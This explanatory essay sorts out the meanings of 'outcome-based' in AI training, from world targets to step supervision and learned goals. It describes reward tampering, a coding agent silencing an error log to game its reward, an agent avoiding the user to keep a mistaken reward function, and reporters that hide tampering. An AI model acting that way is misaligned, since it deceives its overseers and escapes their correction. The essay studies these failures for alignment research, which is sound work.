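# The different meanings of "outcome-based" in AI alignment

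## What "outcome" can refer to when an AI system is trained

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Writers in the field often classify goals, training methods and finished systems as "outcome-based" or not, and base safety advice on this distinction. But the label covers at least five different properties, and a method or system that has one may lack the others. Telling them apart requires a little knowledge of how developers train current systems, and applying each meaning to the same example helps.

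### Reward, policy and episode

Most of the argument concerns reinforcement learning, one of the later stages in building a model. A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers first set by training the model to predict text. In reinforcement learning, developers then reward the model for desirable outputs and penalise it for undesirable ones (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The model attempts a task, a person or a program gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model does not need access to its score for this to work. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training as repeatedly shifting the weights to make good tokens more likely, where tokens are the word fragments that a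 language model produces one after another.

Training changes an AI system's policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the model as the policy. Researchers can also define actions that are longer than one token. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained models on grade-school arithmetic problems and treated each line of working as one action. The lines make up the trace, and the last line gives the final answer.

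*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) states the aim of training in one formula:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ is a programming problem from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a program that the policy $\pi$ with weights $\theta$ writes for it, and $R(x,y)$ is the reward for that program. $J$ is the average reward, and training adjusts $\theta$ to raise it. The formula doesn't specify how $R$ is determined, and most of the confusion about outcomes starts there. In this version, $R$ depends only on the problem and the program, not on anything that happens after someone installs the program.

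In the standard definition, set out in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), an episode runs from a starting state to a terminal state, and the policy learns to maximise the expected total reward in between, sometimes with later rewards discounted. For chatbots, episodes have mostly been short. A user asks something and the model answers, perhaps after reasoning or using a tool. Silver and Sutton observe in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that little or no information carries over to the next exchange. The designer chooses where an episode ends. Uesato and colleagues treated each step of a solution as a separate episode in one of their methods, but a designer could also let an episode run for a month.

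### A payment service that loses transactions

Suppose a company runs a payment service, and occasionally a payment leaves one account and never arrives in the other. An engineer asks a coding agent, a language model connected to tools such as a file editor and a terminal, to fix this. The agent reads the code, reasons in writing about the likely cause, makes edits, and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The company installs the patch, and over the next month the service loses either some transactions or none.

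The company wants no transaction to be lost. This is the world target, and it is met or missed whether or not anybody measures it. The company also has a suite of automated tests, and "the tests pass" is an indicator, a reading that is supposed to go along with the world target. The agent's reasoning and edits are the trace, the patch is the final result, and the losses over the next month are the later consequence. There is also the goal, if any, that the agent has after training.

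One of these can easily succeed while another fails. The tests might send payments one at a time, while the fault appears only when two payments reach the same account at the same instant. The tests would then pass and the losses would continue. Or the patch might be good, but the losses continue because the fault was in a partner bank's software. People who say they care about "the outcome" could mean the world target, the passing tests, the patch or the month's losses, and the context does not always make clear which.

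### Five questions

A goal can concern the world itself, such as "no transaction is lost", or a measurement of it, such as "the test suite passes". A goal is outcome-based in the world-target sense if it concerns the world itself. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives an example of how the two can differ. A designer wants an apricot on a plate, and a human observer presses a reward button on seeing one there, so a convincing fake earns the same reward. Similarly, *CodeMidas* (2026), a paper on training coding agents with rewards from tests, cites work that documented incorrect patches passing the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of software repairs.

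In the final-result sense of the term, used by Uesato and colleagues, supervision is outcome-based if it covers only the final result and process-based if it covers every step of the reasoning. Ought, a research organisation, has used similar definitions to place whole systems on a spectrum. The distinction depends more on what is scored than on how many scores there are. For example, *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, gives a basic reward of +1 only if the final patch passes a hidden set of tests, which cannot separate a robust fix from a lucky one. *Orchard* therefore adds a second score, for which a language model reads the entire trace and rates habits such as writing a test that reproduces the fault, as independently as possible of whether the patch passed. This second score is process-based even though it is a single number given after the work is over.

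A reward is outcome-based in the checked-answer sense when a program computes it by checking the final answer. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert dates to the autumn of 2024. In coding papers, this sense tends to overlap with the final-result sense because researchers usually score a finished program by running tests on it. *RM -RF* (2026), for example, applies "outcome-based RL" to training that gives reward only when a complete program passes its tests. Both senses fit that training, so a reader can't tell from the phrase alone which one applies to a task that has no tests.

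Programs can check steps as well. *RM -RF* describes earlier work that labelled individual lines of code automatically by compiling altered versions of them. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a researcher writes down a pattern of actions, and a program awards points to traces that match it, without a human judge. One specification gives points for alternating between edits and tests. Another gives points for going straight from edits to submission and deducts points for testing, so a trace with regular testing can score well under the first and badly under the second.

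Feedback is outcome-based in the real-consequence sense if the score depends on what happened after the action. Silver and Sutton distinguish "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its effects, from "grounded" rewards, which measure the effects. They add that a person can supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good. An expert who rates only the recipe is prejudging it. The distinction is less clear for software, because running a test also means executing the code and observing the result. In the payment example, the action that matters is putting the patch into the live service, so a test run beforehand on a separate copy does not measure the effects of that action.

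In the learned-goal sense, a trained system is outcome-based if it chooses actions based on the future states it predicts they will bring about. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* gives the example of a chess program that searches far ahead and picks its moves by the positions it predicts they will lead to. "Goal" here means what the system's choices are directed towards, and need not imply feelings.

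### Three ways to train the same agent

The company could train its coding agent in several ways. Three of them are enough to show that knowing the answer to one question is little help in predicting the answer to the next.

Under *test reward*, a program runs the test suite on the finished patch. In the strict version, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In the softer version, which *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward* also studies, the reward is the share of tests passed, so a patch that passes 38 of 40 tests earns 0.95 instead of 0. The finer grading gives the training algorithm more information, but the score still depends only on the patch, not on how the agent wrote it.

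Under *edit review*, an experienced engineer reads each edit that the agent proposes and scores it before anyone runs it. Training then treats the edit as an episode of its own, an arrangement that researchers call myopic. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* reconstructs a safety proposal of this type, which the AI strategy writer Holden Karnofsky had described. Its central rule is that no training signal should ever pass through a stretch in which actions take effect in the real world and their consequences play out. (The proposal's name is a trap, since most machine-learning papers use "process supervision" for any scoring of steps, whenever it takes place.)

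Under *loss reward*, the company installs the patch. A month later, its accountants compare the service's ledger with the banks' statements and count the missing payments. The reward is higher when fewer payments are missing.

| Question | Test reward | Edit review | Loss reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| World or measurement? | Instruction: the world. Reward: a measurement (test results) | Instruction: the world. Reward: a measurement (the engineer's scores) | Instruction: the world. Reward: a measurement (the accountants' count) |
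| End product or each step? | End product | Each step | End product, through its effects |
| Does a program do the checking? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the score depend on what happened after the action? | No | No | Yes |
| What does the trained agent want? | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

The reward $R$ depends on different things in the three arrangements. Test reward is a function of the problem and the patch, $R(x,y)$. Edit review gives each edit $e_t$ a separate reward, $r(x, e_1, \dots, e_t)$, that takes the earlier edits into account. Loss reward needs a record $z$ of what the service did during the month, which the original formula does not contain. That record depends on the patch and also on customers, partner banks and luck.

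The middle rows of the table can change one at a time. If a senior engineer replaces the test suite and passes or fails the finished patch, the checking is no longer automatic, but the score still depends on the end product and not on what happens in the following month. If a program like the one in *Agent trajectories as programs* replaces the engineer in edit review, the checking becomes automatic, but the scores still apply to the steps.

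Feedback on small pieces of work can also come from what happens afterwards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent Composer this way. Cursor gives users versions of the model, observes how they respond, and turns the responses into rewards, in a cycle of about five hours. Feedback typically arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that with longer tasks users will be judging "a complete outcome rather than a single edit in isolation". They use "outcome" to mean the final result, but their method is already outcome-based in the real-consequence sense when users respond to single edits.

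The top row has the same answer in every column because all three rewards are computed from records, and any record can be wrong. Even the accountants' count is an indicator, because it misses any payment that neither the ledger nor the banks' statements show. Waiting for real consequences may bring the measurement closer to the world target, but it is still a measurement. The company can, however, change the goal it states. If the engineer tells the agent to make the test suite pass instead of to stop the losses, the stated goal is no longer outcome-based in the world-target sense, even if every reward in the table stays the same.

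The bottom row is the same throughout for another reason. The company can fill in the other four rows by reading its instructions and training code, because those rows describe a goal that people hold or a procedure that people designed. The learned-goal sense describes the agent that training produces, and the code does not determine that agent's goals. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) lists goals that the same training process might leave in a future system: the goals in its written specification, what its developers intended, a distorted version of either, high reward itself, something that merely correlated with reward during training, or something else. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that the same argument supports several such motivations, namely that a system with any one of them would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours.

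Suppose an agent that writes code for a payment service was rewarded in training for passing tests, and scored very well. It may want customers' money to arrive, or it may only want the test suite to pass, and as long as the tests are sound it will write much the same patches in either case. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. The agent's motivation would affect its patches once it came across a mistaken test that passed only if the service dropped a payment.

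## Goals about the world and goals about measurements of it

An instruction such as "stop losing payments" is outcome-based in the world-target sense. It is easy to give, but training a system to act on it is hard, because training works through signals such as test results and button presses. Arbital calls a goal like stopping the losses an environmental goal, because it concerns something in the environment rather than the data the system receives.

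### The apricot and the reward button

In Arbital's apricot example, there are four ways for the AI to be rewarded without an apricot on the plate. It could fool the observer with a fake or gain control of the observer's reward button. It could also change the relation between the button and the signal it receives, so that something other than the usual press counts as reward, or take over the reward channel itself, bypassing the button. A more attentive observer could help against the fake, but not in the other three cases, because the observer's judgement no longer determines the reward in them.

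Arbital also sketches an untested toy version of the problem. Hidden variables $E_{1,t}, \dots, E_{n,t}$ describe the environment at time $t$. The designer cares only about $E_{1,t}$, which is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise. The agent gets a percept $S_t$, which depends on the hidden variables in some complicated way, as a camera picture depends on a room. It takes an action $A_t$ and receives a reward $R_t$, which depends on the environment and the action. The action also affects the environment at the next time step.

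At first the designer restricts the actions. If an action is a list of numbers, for example, the designer might clip each number to the range from 0 to 0.5. Under this restriction the agent can change only the first $m$ variables. The others, which could stand for things like a wax apricot or a rewired button, stay at zero, and while they do, the reward equals the goal:

$$E_{m+1,t} = \dots = E_{n,t} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; R_t = E_{1,t}$$

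Later the designer lifts the restriction. Some non-zero values of the other variables now produce reward with no apricot on the plate, and the agent can bring them about more easily than it can supply apricots. Arbital predicts that, with current training methods, the agent will produce apricots in the early phase and switch to the easier route afterwards. The designer could not have foreseen this from the early records, because $R_t$ and $E_{1,t}$ had the same value in all of them. An agent directed at the reward would have earned the same scores as one directed at the apricot.

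A solution has to produce an agent that uses its wider range of actions to supply apricots more effectively, so switching off learning doesn't count. Giving the agent a percept that always tracks the apricot and that no action can disturb doesn't count either, because outside the toy problem an advanced AI could put a screen in front of any camera. Arbital has two suggestions. The designer could use the statistics of causal models to try to pick out $E_1$ as the hidden cause of the percepts while the AI is still passive. Or the designer could widen the range of actions in stages, using an extra signal $Q$ to mark each fake way of getting reward, then switch $Q$ off and see whether the agent has learned to avoid such methods in general. In a remark on the page, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the staged method would be easier to try but might teach too narrow a lesson. An agent that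 had learned only not to interfere with the button might stop supplying apricots if somebody else interfered with it.

### Choosing by a proxy

The apricot problem resembles Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give a compact notation for such failures. A system can be in various states $s$. $G(s)$ is how good a state is by the true goal, and $M(s)$ is how good it looks by a proxy. A regulator, meaning whoever does the choosing, knows too little to act on $G$ and so allows only the states with

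$$M(s) \ge c$$

for some threshold $c$. In the payment example, $G$ is the world target and $M$ the indicator.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this can go wrong. The mildest is plain noise. If $M$ is $G$ plus a random error, states with high readings tend to have both high true values and positive errors. For instance, if the goal and the error follow independent bell curves around zero with the same spread, a state that measures 4 has an expected true value of only 2, though choosing by $M$ still helps. A proxy can also fail at extremes, as a wind gauge does if it reads too low beyond its design limits. Acting on the proxy can break its connection with the goal, as when a teacher improves students' grades by altering them. A separate agent pursuing its own goals can also break that connection. One version of this is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that the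 British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

Suppose the payment service writes an entry in an error log whenever a payment disappears, and the company rewards its coding agent for reducing the number of entries. The agent can fix the fault or stop the service from writing the entries. The numbers below are invented and use the same units.

| Action | Cost | Gain in indicator | Gain in world target | Indicator gain minus cost | World-target gain minus cost |
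|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | 4 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Silence the error log | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An objective defined over the log picks silencing, by 9 to 6. An objective defined over the payments picks the repair and ranks silencing below doing nothing. If the company only accepts actions that raise the indicator by some minimum, a stricter minimum won't help, because both actions pass at 10 and neither passes at 11. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, silencing the log is metric manipulation, since it sets $M$ directly and leaves everything else alone. (When an agent does this in response to an incentive, they count it as a cobra effect.)

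The company can still get its repair. If the agent cannot edit the log, the repair is the best option under both objectives, much as the reward and the apricot coincide during the restricted phase of Arbital's toy problem. The company could also audit the log. If an audit catches silencing with probability $q$ and cancels the gain, silencing is worth $10(1-q) - 1$ on average. This drops below 6 once $q$ exceeds 0.3, so even an audit that misses most silencing can be enough. But the audit is another indicator, and if reliably defeating it reduced the agent's payoff by less than 3, the agent would go back to silencing the log.

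### Judging plans by the current goal

Some of the trouble comes from how an agent uses its reward, and a different design removes that part. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski contrasts standard reinforcement learners, which try to predict their reward and act to maximise it, with observation-utility agents. An observation-utility agent scores a plan's predicted results with its current utility function, a rule that assigns a number to how good something is. Suppose the plan is to rewrite the reward program so that it always returns the top score. The reinforcement learner rates this plan highly because it predicts that it will get the top score. The observation-utility agent still evaluates the predicted future with its current utility function, which gives no credit for the rewrite. Both designs are idealisations, and developers don't explicitly program a language model to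 make decisions in either way.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, express a closely related change in one line. Write $s_t$ for the state of the environment at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ for the reward function in force at that time, $k$ for the present and $T$ for the last step. The objective changes from

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{T} R(s_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{to}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{T} R(s_t;\Theta_k)$$

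In one example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks. The user corrects it if the agent passes by, and the agent can change it by stepping on certain tiles. A standard reinforcement learner does best by making both rewards positive and collecting everything. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function gains nothing from changing the function that way. But if it also takes into account how its goal might later change, it avoids the user, keeps the mistaken function and gathers rocks. A version that plans as if its goal would never change doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. An agent that protects its current goal from tampering can therefore also protect a mistake in that goal.

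None of this changes what the reward function takes as input. Demski imagines an agent with a classifier that recognises successful bridge-building on camera. Playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera would score well whether the agent predicts its reward or judges plans by its current classifier. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grids, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own lens. They also note that when the computer scientist Daniel Dewey introduced observation-utility agents in 2011, he defined their reward function over the history of actions and observations. So an agent with no incentive to rewrite its reward program can still have a goal that concerns only measurements.

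An obvious next step is to define the goal over the agent's model of the world instead of its camera feed. Demski describes a system that learns such a model purely by predicting, while a separate classifier learns from labelled examples which situations in the model count as bridge-building. A plan to play a video would then fail because it involves no bridge. But people have to supply the labels, so "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building for this system" always fits the examples at least as well as "bridge-building" does. No extra negative example can rule it out, because people would have to label the same example both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building. Demski tentatively suggests having people also judge invented cases, including worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. Someone would then have to explain the system's concepts to the people judging, which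 is itself a hard problem.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Demski wrote with Scott Garrabrant, adds a case in which the agent correctly locates value in what people want. It might still give them a drug that makes them want only the drug, because that desire is easier to satisfy.

### Stating the target in the system's own concepts

A goal about the world has to refer to the system's internal representation of the relevant part of the world, and the designer may not know where to find that representation. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates this with the seemingly precise goal of making as much diamond as possible, where the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Even with unlimited computing power, the programmer might not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or how the system represents it.

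Arbital's test case is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its inputs. Each explanation is a program that predicts those inputs, such as the next bits from a webcam. The programmer can read the predicted bits because they match the webcam's format, but has no general way to tell from the program's inner workings how many diamonds it represents. The programmer can therefore only give AIXI goals about its inputs, which it can satisfy with pictures of diamonds.

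Suppose the programmer instead forces every explanation to consist of classical atoms, so that carbon bonds are easy to count. Because the real world runs on quantum physics, the simplest explanation that fits would be an enormous computer made of classical atoms that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent would try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe around that computer and would give no value to diamonds in our universe. According to Arbital, similar mismatches should appear long before an AI discovers new physics, for example when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

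*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, brings the problem closer to practical machine learning. It describes a hypothetical AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show, given the footage so far and a proposed series of actions. People rate the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search looks for actions whose predicted footage that model rates highly. A complicated enough plan could make the footage look fine by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. Yet the predictor must in some sense have information about the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the footage correctly.

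Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People could train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. They agree whenever people are right. When tampering fools people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. If people mislabel even a few easy cases, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

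Simulating a person's whole picture of the world sounds more complicated than looking up one fact, so training could penalise complexity to discourage it. But the translation can get longer as the predictor grows, while the complexity of simulating a person stays the same, so at some size the human simulator may become the simpler option. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead proposes finding out why the diamond appears on camera in normal cases, then checking whether it appears for the same reason in a new case. This needs a formal account of what explains a model's output, which the Center did not yet have when it proposed the idea. How far any of this applies to a particular model has to be tested. Christiano and colleagues reason about the worst case, and they allow that language models may mostly use the same concepts as people.

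### Who calls this "outcome"

Hardly anybody in this literature uses "outcome-based" for a goal about the world. The usual terms are these:

| Work | What the designer cares about | What stands in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbital | Environmental goal | Sense percept |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | Goal | Metric or proxy |
| Everitt and colleagues | Intended task | Observed reward |
| Christiano and colleagues | Predicted reality | Predicted observation |

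*The Pointers Problem* describes human values as a function of latent (hidden) variables, and *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives agents different types of utility functions. Where "outcome" appears, it mostly has its everyday meaning. *Embedded Agency* uses "expected outcomes of plans" for what an observation-utility agent evaluates, and those outcomes may be only predicted observations. Everitt and colleagues use "outcome principles" as a technical term for whether an agent's plans allow for later changes to its reward function. The closest match to the world-target sense of "outcome-based" is in informal discussion, where people sometimes contrast utility functions over outcomes with utility functions over sensory information. So a reader who sees "outcome-based" in a machine-learning paper shouldn't assume it has that sense.

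### Why every reward is an indicator

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the difference with a cleaning robot. The designer wants a clean office, but the robot's cameras give it only an imperfect view of part of the office. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess, it can get a perfect score by turning off its cameras. Any reward, even the score in a board game, also comes from a physical process, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and a sufficiently capable agent could interfere with that process.

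In principle, a designer could reward the right thing without seeing it directly, because for a goal about a partly hidden world, there is always some reward function over actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that such a function often involves complicated long-term dependencies that make it prohibitively hard to use. Everitt and colleagues give an extreme example, a function that gives reward only for as long as the agent has followed a policy that reliably does the task. Writing that function would usually be harder than writing the policy itself, which would make training unnecessary.

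Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much stronger conclusion, that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. They argue that a specified objective is in practice always a proxy for what the developer meant, that training doesn't fully satisfy even the specified objective, and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to make things worse. The claim about proxies is well supported, but the conclusion also requires that the gap between proxy and intention become harmful as optimisation increases. They argue that this is plausibly the default, but that doesn't show it holds for any given reward. With the bell-curve errors described earlier, selecting harder on the proxy keeps helping, though the real improvement is only half the measured one.

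So almost no current training is outcome-based in the world-target sense. All three rewards for the payment agent were indicators, and so is the result of any automatic checker, which can pass a wrong answer. The exceptions are tasks whose target is a property of the output itself, such as writing a sentence of exactly ten words, provided the program counts the words correctly.

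## Scoring the final result or scoring each step of the reasoning

Even if every reward is an indicator, a designer still has to choose whether to score only the final result or each step toward it. The final-result sense of "outcome-based" is about this choice. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought described the contrast in a 2022 essay. Later that year, Uesato and colleagues published what they believed was the first experimental paper on it.

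### Two ideas in one definition

Ought describes outcome-based systems as built on "end-to-end optimization, with supervision of final results". In end-to-end optimization, training adjusts all parts of a system together to improve one overall score. A process-based system instead divides the task into pieces that people can understand, and people supervise the reasoning steps directly.

Ought's main outcome-based example is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data or hard-coded rules. One of its neural networks turns observations into an internal state, a second predicts the next state after a move, and a third suggests moves and estimates how good the state is. Training tunes all three together to earn reward and to be consistent with one another, so the internal states need not match anything a player would recognise, even though the second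 network looks like a model of the game. Ought's process-based example is a literature review on iron supplements. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks whether each one is relevant and was a randomised trial, discards the weak ones and summarises the rest. People can demonstrate and correct each subtask separately.

The definition combines where the score applies with whether people can understand the system's parts, though a system can have either property without the other.

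| | Score on the final result | Score on each step |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that people can't interpret | MuZero | One large network, with every line of its written working scored |
| Parts with roles that people understand | A question-answering system whose search queries are tuned to get good ratings for the final answer | The literature review, with corrections for each subtask |

Ought places the question-answering system between the two extremes. The top right cell matters most for language models because nearly all the experiments on step scoring belong there. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside the network rather than in the text it writes. Scoring each line of that text therefore doesn't make the system process-based in Ought's full sense.

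In another of Ought's examples, an outcome-based business adviser learns from the returns on its decisions, while a process-based one imitates actions that a supervisor approves before the results are known. The two differ in when the judgement happens, a distinction that belongs to the real-consequence sense of "outcome-based". Ought's case for the safety of process-based systems draws on all of these properties, so an experiment that changes only whether the score applies to the final result or to each step tests just part of that case.

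### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems with worked solutions and whole-number final answers. They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. They left wrong answers out of the second measure because a simple check catches those, whereas a bad explanation of a right answer is much harder to filter out.

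The most process-based method was imitation, in which the model learned to reproduce the worked solutions line by line. For the most outcome-based method, the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt and had the model write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions with the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers scored its most common answer.

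| Training | Final-answer error | Trace error | Range for trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |

Final-answer training got almost as many answers right as step-by-step training and used far less supervision, between one and four tokens per problem instead of hundreds. Its explanations were worse, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The low end of each error range counts an explanation as wrong only if both raters marked an error, and the high end counts it if either did.

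In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to work out how many masks he uses every two days. The model trained on final answers correctly multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and answered 12. Uesato and colleagues deliberately picked a bad case, but it shows that a check of the final answer gives full marks to a solution with the correct answer even though its second line is nonsense.

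### A model trained on answers that checks steps

Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models on different labels. Both models read a solution and estimate after each line whether it is correct. For the outcome-supervised model, every line gets the same label, which depends only on whether the final answer matched the reference. For the process-supervised model, people marked the first line with a major mistake. The lines before it count as correct, and that line and all later ones count as incorrect.

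For the face-mask solution, the outcome labels would mark every line correct, while the human labels would mark only the first line correct. The labels also differ when a solution starts well but reaches a wrong answer, because the outcome labels mark even the good opening lines incorrect.

The outcome-supervised model behaved much like a step checker. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the final answer internally and comparing it with the one given.

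A model's disagreement with the outcome labels could have a less interesting explanation. When a solution goes wrong in its fifth line, the outcome label for the first line is already "incorrect", though nothing in that line could reveal the later mistake. A model that gives a good opening line a high score would therefore disagree with the label even though its score was reasonable. But Uesato and colleagues found similar results for the last step alone, where the whole solution is available. They also had the outcome-supervised model choose among solutions written by the imitation-trained model, and trace error fell from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with right answers, so a model that only recognised right answers could not have achieved this.

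The researchers then used the outcome-supervised model for training. Instead of keeping solutions with the right answer, they kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, and final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8%, with the reward model also choosing among solutions at test time in both cases. The first of the trace figures is again very noisy, with a range of 2.1% to 22.8%. When training began with imitation, the two reward models gave almost the same results: trace errors of 3.4% with the outcome-supervised one and 3.8% with the process-supervised one. (These two were not independent. Because the human labels were few, covering 1,560 solutions, the researchers started the process-supervised model from the weights of the other.)

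A reward model can learn from final answers and still reward good steps, but Uesato and colleagues warn that maths may be a special case, because a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the score. For instance, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report. A reward model trained to predict those reports could learn to score manipulation highly, and its scores would no longer agree with step labels.

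### Harder problems and a disputed baseline

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a larger study at OpenAI, gave clearer support for step labels. It used MATH, a harder set of problems, and reward models built from GPT-4. A fixed model, which the study did not train with reinforcement learning, wrote many solutions to each problem. A reward model picked the one it scored highest, and a program graded that solution's final answer. The experiment therefore measures how well a reward model finds right answers, while Uesato and colleagues also had people read the reasoning behind them.

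People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in most of them. If the process-supervised model gives line $t$ a probability $p_t$ of being correct, its score for a solution with $T$ lines is

$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

One doubtful line can therefore sink a solution. Nine lines at 0.99 and one at 0.2 give a score of about 0.18.

Choosing solutions this way solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, well ahead of the outcome-supervised model. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the process-supervised model got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions.

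The two models had learned from different data, however. The outcome-supervised model had about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the process-supervised model learned from human-labelled solutions, mostly wrong ones chosen because they looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner comparison with smaller reward models, using the large process-supervised model in place of human labellers. The small models all learned from the same solutions, but with different labels: the large model's label for each step, its single label for the whole solution, or the result of checking the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, and the large model's single label beat the answer check.

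Lightman and colleagues were unsure which of the two single labels was the right baseline for outcome supervision. Checking the answer is more plainly outcome-based, but it passes solutions like the face-mask one, and they thought MATH might exaggerate this weakness. They preferred the large model's label but encouraged readers to decide for themselves.

The large model's single label reflects the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, much like the *Orchard* score that a language model assigns after reading the whole trace. Judged by what it covers, the label is process supervision reduced to one number. Comparing the two single labels therefore shows the benefit of looking at the reasoning at all, and comparing the large model's label with the step labels shows the benefit of locating the mistake. More information about the reasoning gave better results in both comparisons, but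 a reader who sees only "process beats outcome" can't tell which comparison the phrase refers to.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with the earlier study to scale. In their data, a small amount of step supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and a larger amount of step supervision performed better.

### What a total score can reveal

Labelling steps takes more work than checking answers, so it matters whether a learner can recover the information in step labels without having them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a learner can recover nearly all of this information.

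In their setting, an episode has $H$ steps. At step $h$ the agent is in state $s_h$, takes action $a_h$ and earns a reward $r^*(s_h,a_h)$. Process supervision records every one of these rewards, while outcome supervision records only their total. The learner gets $n$ recorded episodes from an old policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$, and looks for a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose totals match the recorded ones as closely as possible. It can then pass $\hat r$ to any algorithm that needs step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor, the error for any new policy $\pi$ is at most

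$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that the policy actually earns, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average according to the fitted function, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. Quadrupling the data halves the bound. $C$ measures how well the old data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes that action in that state to how often the old policy did.

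Surprisingly, $C$ compares single steps rather than whole episodes. Suppose there are ten steps with two possible actions at each, and the actions don't affect the next state. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the same action. The ratio for single steps is 2. For whole episodes it is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, because the old policy had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the new policy's exact sequence. The larger ratio would matter if errors in $\hat r$ cancelled within the old episodes but not in new ones, but Jia and colleagues show that this can't happen much if the future depends only on the current state. When the old episodes reach a state by many routes, errors that differ between routes can't all cancel against what comes afterwards, so the fitted totals would visibly fail to match the observed ones.

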